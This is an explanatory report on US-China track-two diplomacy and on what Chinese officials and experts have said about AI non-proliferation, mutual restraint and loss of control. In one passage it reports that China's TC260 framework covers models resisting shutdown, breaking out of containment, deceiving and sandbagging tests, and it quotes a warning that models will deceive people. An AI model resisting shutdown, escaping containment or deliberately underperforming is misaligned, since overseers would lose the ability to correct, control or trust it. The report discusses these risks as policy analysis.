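# Track-two diplomacy and China's openness to talks on AI non-proliferation

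## What AI non-proliferation could mean, and what track-two diplomacy is

Track-two diplomacy is unofficial contact between people from different countries, often former officials, scholars and scientists, who talk about problems that their governments find hard to discuss directly. Americans and Chinese have used it for years to talk about artificial intelligence (AI). They have discussed AI non-proliferation, an agreement to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, similar to the agreements that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Observers disagree about whether China would entertain such an agreement, partly because people use the word "non-proliferation" for at least three different arrangements.

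Suppose a Chinese scholar, in a closed meeting with American counterparts, says China could support the non-proliferation of dangerous AI. She might mean that both governments should keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists, that only a handful of states should have such models, or that China would stop building them if the United States stopped too. An American who reports only that "China is open to non-proliferation" leaves it unclear which she meant.

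### Three meanings and one dangerous model

It helps to hold one example fixed: an AI model that could help someone without much training to design a dangerous pathogen.

In its narrow meaning, non-proliferation is *non-state denial*, which means keeping an AI model from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. Washington and Beijing may both build the model, keep it and use it. They give up only some of their companies' freedom, since developers would have to guard the model against theft, screen its users and train it to refuse certain requests. Agreeing to this takes smaller concessions from diplomats than anything else called non-proliferation, because terrorists lose the most and take no part in the talks.

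Non-state denial, or keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors, would still require some sacrifice from China because of how AI models spread. Some developers keep a model's trained parameters, called its weights, on their own computers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can run and modify and that the developer can neither recall nor supervise. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in January 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Beijing has since put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth and encouraged its spread through the economy. If DeepSeek's next model could help design a pathogen, non-state denial would mean asking the company not to publish the weights, which would be a real loss to the company and to everyone who builds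 on its work.

Some of a model's abilities can also spread through distillation, even if its weights are secure. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. A group that could never train the pathogen model from scratch might copy some of its abilities this way, if the original's safeguards let enough useful answers through.

Most proposals concern frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues instead defined them as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit dangerous capabilities", a definition repeated in ISD's *Terrorism extremism disinformation and artificial intelligence* (2024), a primer for policy practitioners. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build.) A model that can help with a pathogen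 remains just as dangerous when it is two years behind the best, but by then it no longer meets the first definition, so a rule based on that definition would no longer cover it.

A *have/have-not regime* is modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which a few states keep nuclear weapons and the others forgo them in return for benefits. In an AI version, the United States and China would keep the pathogen-capable model, while countries such as Brazil and Indonesia would promise not to train or acquire one in exchange, perhaps, for vaccines developed with its help or supervised access to a safer version. The countries giving something up are mostly absent from US-China talks. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests similar ideas for unofficial dialogues, including bodies modelled on the International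 Atomic Energy Agency or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and ways to avoid harmful spread to third countries while still sharing AI's benefits. Negotiators would also have to settle whether China is one of the haves, and the American and Chinese sides might not draw the line in the same place.

*Mutual restraint*, the widest and most demanding meaning, would have the leading states themselves hold back. Neither Washington nor Beijing would let its companies train the pathogen-capable model, or both would halt development at an agreed threshold, a red line. Each would give up an ability it could otherwise have had, and each would need some assurance that the other had not carried on in secret. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported in November 2026 that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, had urged Congress to pause advanced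 AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. Her proposal is roughly the American half of mutual restraint, which would require China to do the same.

### Saying yes to one meaning only

A government can consistently want to keep AI from non-state actors while rejecting both mutual restraint and a regime that lets some countries have the technology and denies it to others. China's official position comes close to that combination. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to fight the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. The ministry also wrote that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". It is hard to see how a country could keep to that principle and also tell Indonesia to forgo frontier AI. The ministry asked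 major countries to be prudent and responsible about military AI, but did not ask them to give it up.

Chinese experts made similar distinctions in May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of their statements. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, called the spread of attack capabilities to non-state actors one of the most pressing dangers, but considered a "sweeping cooperation framework" between the two countries "unrealistic". If a sweeping framework is unrealistic, a joint halt to frontier development presumably is too. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wanted cooperation on cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control, meaning AI systems that act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop. She also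 warned against letting global governance become a closed club of a few technological powers, and against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI and open-source models. Her remarks were more about who makes the rules than who may own a frontier model, so they do not strictly rule out a have/have-not regime, but they suggest that such a proposal would be poorly received.

The term "non-proliferation" carries associations from nuclear arms control. In November 2025, China's government published a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, with a chapter on security governance in emerging fields. In its coverage, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presented non-proliferation and the peaceful use of science and technology as parts of a single call for cooperation. In the white paper, China also complains that the existing regime "is compromised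 by pragmatism and double standards", a 
line that FAS's *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* quotes. A Chinese official who endorses non-proliferation may therefore be endorsing a bargain that includes a right to the technology, and may already think that others have broken it.

### How the term entered AI policy

Non-proliferation reached a wide audience in AI policy through *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper uses the word to mean keeping AI capabilities that could serve as weapons away from rogue non-state actors. This is one of three parts of its strategy, along with deterrence and competitiveness, in which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. Deterrence rests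 on what the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through covert action, cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the great powers to hold back from the most destabilising projects, but they expect the threat of sabotage to bring that about. They class this restraint as deterrence, unlike people who hope for a negotiated halt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two objections to relying on such threats: they would more plausibly slow AI progress than stop it for good, and they could lead to military escalation. If the objections are sound, anyone who wants lasting mutual restraint has a reason to seek an agreement, and China's willingness to negotiate matters much more than it does in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's 2025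 strategy.

Hendrycks said in an interview with Lawfare that biology belongs under non-proliferation because a biological capability would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but is less interesting to a superpower. Agreement is therefore easier on pathogens, since neither government loses much that it wants. It is harder on a model that excels at breaking into computer networks, because every intelligence service would want it as well as terrorists.

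The harder case brought the word into official diplomacy. In the spring of 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, exposed serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and officials worried that criminals or terrorists might use it against the financial system. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that on 14 May, during the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He was describing only denial to non-state actors. In the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China. His remarks combined denial to terrorists with competition between states, much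 as *Superintelligence Strategy* does. AI Safety in China noted that the Chinese announcement of the dialogue gave no details of its scope, so Beijing had not publicly adopted Bessent's meaning or any other.

Two months later, Bessent warned that Chinese firms carrying out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" on American models could face sanctions and a place on the Entity List, Washington's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He presented this as an intellectual property issue, but Beijing could easily see it as part of the same policy, with Chinese companies now among those the United States means to keep from advanced AI.

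### The tracks, and who sits in them

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one consists of official talks between governments, such as the first US-China dialogue on AI, which opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Track 1.5 brings serving officials together with non-governmental experts, and track two has only unofficial participants. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) gives these definitions and adds that the unofficial setting allows more flexible discussion of sensitive subjects. Track-two participants' agreement carries limited weight, however, because none of them can bind a government. Their discussions can still reach officials. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes one US-China expert dialogue as helping to inform official discussions.

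Xu and Sun complained that most participants in track-two talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few scientists or people from industry. Participants' backgrounds affect what they are likely to mean by "non-proliferation." A former arms control official will think of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, while an engineer may think first of stolen model weights. IAPS instead uses "proliferation" to mean the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. It warns that the dialogues could contribute to this if participants are careless about what they share.

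On the Chinese side four organisations come up again and again, at different distances from the state.

- The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, where Xiao works, is a university institute under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and it hosts the longest-running track-two dialogue on AI and security, with the Brookings Institution in Washington.
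- The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, which makes it the closest of the four to government.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese experts launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a coalition of existing institutions whose leaders credibly claim government support, though Singer and colleagues found the exact relationship unclear.
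- Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, convenes discussions on AI safety and publishes the newsletter AI Safety in China. It is the furthest from the state.

These distances are easy to overstate in both directions. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main channel for policy ideas who often advise senior leaders, while university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Some of the scientists are not outsiders either. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, is a convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings about extreme risks. Yao may well be speaking only for himself when he warns of catastrophe, but he is hardly a dissident, since Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter of praise.

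### Three views of China's position

Some observers think China is open to a real agreement on dangerous AI, and that its experts' willingness to talk about catastrophe is an early sign of this openness. Others think China wants to manage a few narrow risks it shares with the United States, such as terrorist misuse or an accident that looks like an attack, and has no interest in a treaty. Sceptics think Beijing would reject binding limits, or accept them and then violate them.

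Much of the disagreement is about whom the Chinese participants speak for. AI Safety in China says the expert views it collected in May 2026 do not reflect official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. Readers can therefore treat them as a sign of future policy or dismiss them as unimportant.

The official record is more reliable, but it is thin. In 2024, the two governments affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed to a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and would not restrain either country's AI development. Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed in November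 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. These could be steps towards a larger agreement, but none of them limits which models either country may build.

Whether people object to an agreement also depends on whose access it would restrict. Nobody in these debates objects to denying terrorists a pathogen-design model, but some object when the restrictions would affect developing countries, Chinese companies or users of open-weight models.

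The last issue is compliance, which raises doubts about China, the available verification tools and the United States. In Shapira's October 2026 podcast *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI said that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist. He also called a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

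## The view that China is open to an agreement

The case that China would consider an agreement on dangerous AI rests mostly on statements by Chinese officials and scientists, made in public or to foreign visitors. The fullest collection of these statements is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), updated in October. MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at almost every mental task.

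Such a halt depends on mutual restraint and fails if China keeps building. MIRI therefore has a strong interest in showing that China can be persuaded. Its memo contains useful quotations, but MIRI chose them, and the memo is best read as advocacy.

Other people who think China is open to an agreement want a much more limited one. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes "a growing chorus" in favour of cooperation, including the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby and David Meale, a former deputy chief of mission at the US embassy in Beijing. The article's own proposal is for the two governments to stop AI models from helping bad actors carry out cyberattacks or acquire biological or chemical weapons. Someone could think China would agree to this kind of non-state denial while doubting that it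 would ever join a halt.

Both groups argue against the same objection, that China doesn't care about safety and will never slow down. People in Washington raise it when someone proposes a safety standard or a pause. The podcaster Nathan Labenz calls it "but China" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called this reasoning "complete BS" in Lindsay's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

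### Leaders, diplomats and a standards body

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which DW reported he was attending for the first time. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he said that because AI was "advancing at a staggering speed", countries had to keep improving their safeguards against "loss of control". He called for a global framework based on consensus, along with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, quotes some of the same wording. Such a public statement from the head of the Chinese Communist Party makes it hard to claim that Beijing regards loss of control as a Western fantasy.

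The passage is also easy to overinterpret. The July version of the memo introduced it as a warning that AI "could escape human control". By October MIRI had removed that description and simply quoted the passage, which was sensible because a leader can ask for precautions against something without predicting that it will happen.

MIRI also leaves out parts of the speech that suggest otherwise. CNAS reports that Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and open-weight models would be the easiest way for terrorists to get dangerous capabilities. He repeated China's objection to the "overstretching" of national security, which Fortune (2026) connects to American-led restrictions on technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the title of the address as "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance". Xi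 seems to want rules that keep AI under human control without keeping it from China or from poorer countries. A have/have-not regime would have trouble meeting that condition.

Two of his colleagues made similar appeals in 2025. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", which MIRI explains as a blatant, severe and ignored threat. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the United Nations. Of the three leaders, Ding came closest to the thinking behind mutual restraint because he identified the race as the danger, though he did not say what China would give up to end it.

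Speaking in Shanghai that July, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". The action plan that the conference released the same day, available in English from Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". People normally want a public good to spread, so the Chinese government will need to describe AI differently if it ever proposes to restrict it.

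Analysts who are not campaigning on the issue have also noticed the change in tone among China's leaders. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) article reported that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China's AI community after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the first international meeting on AI safety, which China attended. It argued that the "highest echelons" of the leadership were becoming more wary too, naming Li and Foreign Minister Wang Yi.

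In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world must regulate AI to stop it from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He wanted humanity to have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", a phrase that leaves open who would press it and when. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the Council in September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, he asked major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. The second request is effectively a call for non-state denial.

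At that meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert central control over AI. People who think China is open to an agreement can fairly point out that the United States, rather than China, refused on that occasion.

China's technical standards are mostly for Chinese companies and regulators, so they are better evidence of what the state worries about than its UN speeches, where it is trying to look responsible to foreigners. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's main cybersecurity and AI standards, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. In it, as quoted by MIRI, TC260 describes a self-accelerating trend in AI that includes "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build better AI systems. TC260 wrote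 that whether this might outrun human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". The framework lists disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and it covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment, or deliberately did badly on a test (known as sandbagging).

A year earlier, TC260 had issued guidelines for AI emergencies, which AI Safety in China criticised for mentioning frontier risks only briefly. The two documents have different purposes, so they are only loosely comparable, but concern about frontier risks has clearly reached the people who draft China's technical rules. The passages MIRI quotes describe what could go wrong and don't propose an agreement.

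### The scientists go further

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the most outspoken of the Chinese scientists in the memo. He told the Security Council in July 2023 that there was a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. That year he also signed an open letter on "giant AI experiments" and, later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading American model, for at least six months, so Zeng was asking Chinese laboratories to pause too.

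Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". That June, Andrew Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

In late April 2026 Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the Chinese government, joined a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. Xue complained that existing agreements on AI are "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". The article *MAD problem* describes what appears to be the same evening at the US Capitol. It quotes Xue as speaking of a "mutual interest" in safety and saying, "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe." According to the article,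 both men called for global efforts to regulate AI development and even to slow it.

This is the best evidence for the ambitious version of the view, because two Chinese experts with links to the state came to Washington and supported something close to mutual restraint. Zeng, Xue and Yao all help to lead CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, so they are neither dissidents nor government spokesmen. According to the same article, Chinese experts generally see AI as a source of economic growth, "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon", so Zeng and Xue may be unusual among their colleagues.

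There are signs of concern outside this small group. In an interview that was otherwise sharply critical of the United States, Li Yan of CICIR, the state security think tank, named loss of control and misjudgment between rival powers as two global dangers.

In 2025, a group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts wrote in *Science* that frontier models might need "a more cautious approach" because criminals could misuse open-source ones. The group included employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, two companies that publish their models' weights. Chinese rules currently exempt open-source releases, according to AI Safety in China's summary of the article.

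The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety also rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in a column that Jewish World Review republished in September 2026. This growth is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would sign.

### What Western visitors heard

People most often cite the account of Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations who went to China in early 2026 to promote his biography of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Over eight days in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, he visited AI institutes and companies such as Huawei, Ant Group and Hikvision and had, by his estimate, about 30 conversations about AI. He told The Wire China that people kept raising AI safety without his mentioning it. Friends who had served in the Biden administration had led him to expect the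 opposite, because they had tried to talk to the Chinese about safety and "got nowhere", he told Ferriss (2026).

The two experiences are compatible. The Biden officials presumably dealt with the Chinese government, while Mallaby mostly met academics and executives. His audiences had also come to hear the author of a book about a man who fears the technology he is building, so their desire to talk about safety is less surprising than he suggests.

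Mallaby tested his impression on the book's translator, who agreed that there was "an elite conversation" about safety but warned him that "there isn't much willingness in the Communist Party to do anything but accelerate". Mallaby repeats the warning and says he is not at all certain a deal is available. He had a more encouraging encounter at a dinner in Beijing, where he met a university president who was in the city to advise one of China's two annual political assemblies on AI and who seemed to take the subject seriously.

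The non-proliferation treaty that Mallaby describes in his articles and interviews is his own proposal. He sets it out in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States and China would agree that powerful open-weight models are too dangerous to release. They would then supply AI to other countries on condition that those countries did not release such models either, much as the NPT did with civilian nuclear power. He thinks the rest of the world would have to accept, because no other country can build the whole technology for itself. The treaty is meant to keep powerful AI from non-state actors, but it would do this by dividing countries into haves and have-nots, with China among the haves.

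Mallaby argues from China's interests that it would want a non-proliferation treaty. Beijing doesn't want hackers to crash the internet or terrorists to obtain biological weapons, and, as he told Ferriss, "They love regulating the internet". He also expects Chinese companies to restrict their most dangerous models for domestic reasons, and one Chinese chief executive told him privately that he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open-weight. These are sensible grounds for asking Beijing whether it would support a treaty. But Mallaby does not report that he put the idea to anyone in China, or that anyone there endorsed it, so his account cannot confirm the stronger claim that Chinese interlocutors favour one.

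In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), former Pentagon official Mark Beall describes meetings with Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and national security strategists. When he remarked in one meeting that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

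Beall's anecdote concerns only one remark, but he wants a deal and had no obvious reason to invent a story that supports a sceptic. It also fits what Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, told Mallaby on the podcast. McGuire said that the Chinese regard arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to make it lose the Cold War, and he inferred that they would not have been receptive to a joint regime for AI. The comparisons with nuclear treaties that American advocates find encouraging may therefore put some Chinese listeners off.

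Beall's counterparts complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing power and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, always in that order. They then asked to "shift the conversation from competition to managed risk", which is a more modest goal than a treaty. According to Domino Theory, McGuire thinks China treats the American wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. The order of the complaints fits his theory, but it would be just as natural for people who wanted to cooperate and thought the chip controls were in the way.

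Labenz spent two weeks in China in 2026 and came home the most hopeful of the three. He found a "real meaningful culture of AI safety" among Chinese companies, researchers and regulators. In the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, he adds that nobody he met used the language of a race, and he quotes one person who said, "There could be war. I'm really worried about that." He agreed not to name the people he spoke to, so listeners cannot tell whether a remark came from an official or an engineer. He also acknowledges that the episode on US-China relations is more opinion than reporting.

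### From concern to commitment

A person can fear catastrophe without wanting international rules, or want rules without accepting limits at home, but advocates often treat all these statements as evidence of the same thing. For each of ten statements, the table shows whether the speaker recognises a catastrophic risk or a loss of human control, asks for international rules, accepts limits on China's own AI development, and names non-proliferation or a treaty. The answers are based on the words the sources quote or report, so "no" means only that those words lack the element.

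| Speaker and date | Standing | Catastrophic risk | International rules | Limits on China | Non-proliferation or treaty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng, signing the pause letter, March 2023 | State-linked scientist | Yes | No | Yes | No | MIRI |
| Zhang Jun, July 2023 | Official | Yes | Yes | No | No | MIRI |
| Ding Xuexiang, January 2025 | Official | Yes | Yes | No | No | MIRI |
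| Xiao Qian, April 2025 | State-linked expert | Yes | No | No | No | MIRI |
| Andrew Yao, June 2025 | State-linked scientist | Yes | No | No | No | MIRI |
| Li Qiang, July 2025 | Official | No | Yes | No | No | MIRI |
| Ma Zhaoxu, September 2025 | Official | No | Yes | Partly | No | AI Safety in China |
| Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, April 2026 | State-linked experts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | MIRI; *MAD problem* |
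| Xi Jinping, July 2026 | Official | Yes | Yes | No | No | MIRI; CNAS |
| TC260, September 2026 | State standards body | Yes | No | No | No | MIRI |

Eight of the ten recognise a catastrophic risk and six ask for international rules. Only two clearly accept limits on China's own development, and none mentions non-proliferation or a treaty.

Some of these judgements are debatable. Ding's "gray rhino" may be too vague to count as a catastrophe. Ma gets a "partly" because he asked the major powers, which include China, to hold back on one class of weapon. The last column slightly understates his position, since he asked for non-state denial without using the term. Changing any of these judgements would not alter the pattern much.

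The two clear cases of accepting limits both involve Yi Zeng. Apart from him and Xue, no one in the table proposes that China slow down or stop. The officials ask for rules without saying what the rules would forbid China to do, and any claim about the government's willingness has to depend mostly on the officials' statements.

One of the most confident claims that Beijing wants arms control comes from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, which writes that China has "a strong preference for international arms control on AI technologies". It believes that Beijing expects to cheat while the Americans obey. McGuire thinks that China dislikes arms control, so American sceptics disagree about whether China would refuse a treaty or sign one too readily.

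### Would a government say so first?

People who think China is open to an agreement respond to the empty columns by arguing that governments signal before they negotiate. They say no competent diplomat announces a concession before the other side has offered anything, least of all when that side has just rejected global governance at the UN. On this view, Xi's speech matters because an official who wants to explore an agreement on loss of control can now quote it in support. Labenz refers to an analysis by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, on how a leader's speech gives everyone below him "something to cite".

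Mallaby also argues that Americans who call China untrustworthy forget that their predecessors negotiated with Nikita Khrushchev, who put missiles in Cuba, and that the NPT followed only six years after that crisis. His history is a bit compressed, because Khrushchev had lost power by 1964 and other Soviet leaders concluded the treaty in 1968. The larger problem, which McGuire raised with him, is that China did not join the NPT until 1992. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to stop a weapon from spreading, but the rival in that case was the Soviet Union.

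The reply about signalling is convincing for the last column, since it is unreasonable to expect a Chinese vice premier to name a treaty that no government has proposed. It is less convincing for limits on China's own development, because a government can publicly offer restraint without conceding anything if it makes the offer conditional on the other side doing the same. For decades, Beijing has made this kind of offer on nuclear weapons by urging the other nuclear powers to join it in a treaty promising never to use them first. None of the officials in the table has said that China would stop AI development at some threshold if the United States did, although Xi would give up little by making that offer and it would put Washington in an awkward position.

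They might have a good reason, since a halt today would leave China behind by three to eight months, on the various estimates Mallaby gives. A halt could suit China if both countries stopped at a level that neither had reached. Even Labenz, who wants a deal more than most people do, calls technological leadership and self-sufficiency "nonnegotiable" parts of the Chinese strategy. If he is right, China will be much more willing to discuss a threshold it can still advance to than one that preserves the current American lead.

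## The view that China wants to manage narrow risks, not sign a treaty

Most Chinese policy experts who write about AI talks with the United States ask for much less than a halt or a treaty. They want the two governments to warn each other about accidents, agree on what terms such as "loss of control" mean, and compare ways of testing models. Observers who think China wants only to manage narrow risks take these requests at face value.

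The evidence comes mainly from five people at three institutions. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Fu Ying belong to Tsinghua's CISS, and Cai Cuihong to Fudan University. Liu Chong heads a centre for science, technology and strategy at CICIR, the state security think tank. All five are linked to the state, but none speaks as an official. Because three belong to the same centre, agreement among the five is weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be.

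### Small steps and shared terms

In *Beyond the AI Race* (May 2026), Xiao wrote that calls for sweeping cooperation frameworks "may be unrealistic", which is milder than the "unrealistic" in AI Safety in China's summary of her essay. Her reason is that officials who think of AI as a race distrust the other side and tend to see even its precautions as manoeuvres. She is particularly worried that a government could mistake a malfunction for an attack, since AI systems act so fast that it would have little time to check.

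Xiao therefore proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises that simulate failures and misunderstandings, talks about terminology, and a way for the two sides to contact each other after an incident whose cause is unclear. None of these measures would restrict who can obtain a model. Although she named non-state actors among the dangers, her proposals in May mostly aimed to stop the two governments from misreading each other.

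By September, Xiao's first priority was the misuse of AI by non-state actors, which she called "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, an article for *Foreign Policy* (Xiao, 2026). She suggested that the two governments identify critical infrastructure that deserves protection, draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, make their watermarking systems compatible, and work together against fraud and deepfakes.

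Of the five experts' proposals, this comes closest to denying AI to non-state actors, but most of these measures deal with what criminals do with AI once they have it. Elsewhere in her article, she proposes measures that might affect whether they get it, such as common expectations for testing before release and "responsible release practices", but as remedies for malfunctions.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes building on the two governments' 2024 statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. He would bring in Britain, France and Russia and extend the principle to other strategic weapons, which track-two participants could begin to identify. He would also break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for the risks that AI adds at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear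 command and communications unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on red lines for its use there.

Sun's nuclear proposal would limit how nuclear powers use AI but leave them free to build any model and sell it to anyone, so it is not non-proliferation in any of the three senses. He mentions terrorists separately, in a list of shared non-military risks, but does not propose a way to keep models from them. His idea of widening the principle may have some official support, since Bessent's account of the November summit, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), covers all "major military actions".

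Cai (2026) focuses more on the terms on which China would take part, the first of which is reciprocity. In *Shared safety responsibility*, a column for the state newspaper China Daily, she wrote that China could support compatible evaluation formats and exchanges on testing methods, but would not treat one country's test results as an international standard. She also ruled out "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters". This would be a serious obstacle to mutual restraint, since inspectors checking whether a company had trained a forbidden model would probably ask to see some of those things.

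Her other conditions are that the talks cover only a limited set of high-risk issues and that governance remain open to developing countries through bodies such as the United Nations and BRICS. In an August interview published by Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she said that expectations "should not be set too high" and that cooperation was unlikely to focus soon on core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips or military uses.

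She still saw room for common methods of assessing models, including whether a model makes biological or chemical weapons easier to produce. Such assessments could help governments identify which models to keep from terrorists and other non-state actors, though she did not say what anyone should do with a model that fails.

### Liu Chong and the question of stopping

Liu set out his proposal at the end of September, just after Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Choi describes it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a report for the South Korean news agency Newspim based on a story in the *South China Morning Post*. Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He prefers a system in which the two countries adjust their response as a risk grows, using terms that governments, companies and researchers all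 understand. The two countries would not need to adopt the same industrial policy or share model parameters.

His examples of what the shared terms should settle go further than the rest of the proposal suggests. They include how much autonomy in an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when the risk is so large that developers should slow or stop training.

The third example, a common standard for when to stop training, is a form of mutual restraint. Liu does not offer a halt in Chinese training, and Choi's account is at least two steps removed from his own words. But any negotiated halt would need such a standard, and the idea comes from an expert at the Chinese institution closest to the security services. An account that cites Liu as evidence that China wants only to manage accidents is incomplete without this example.

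Liu and Sun seem to disagree about red lines because they are discussing different things. A decision to launch a nuclear weapon passes through known steps, so negotiators can specify the steps at which a person must be present. Nobody can yet say as precisely when an AI system has become too autonomous.

Qi (2025), a Peking University scholar, made a related distinction more formally in *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"). He sorted AI relations between countries into four types, ranging from joint development to cautious separation, according to how high a risk is and how easily the parties can identify it. He associated easily identified risks with technical problems, and less easily identified ones with complex interactions and long-term, indirect effects. On this approach, whether China wants to cooperate on AI depends on the risk.

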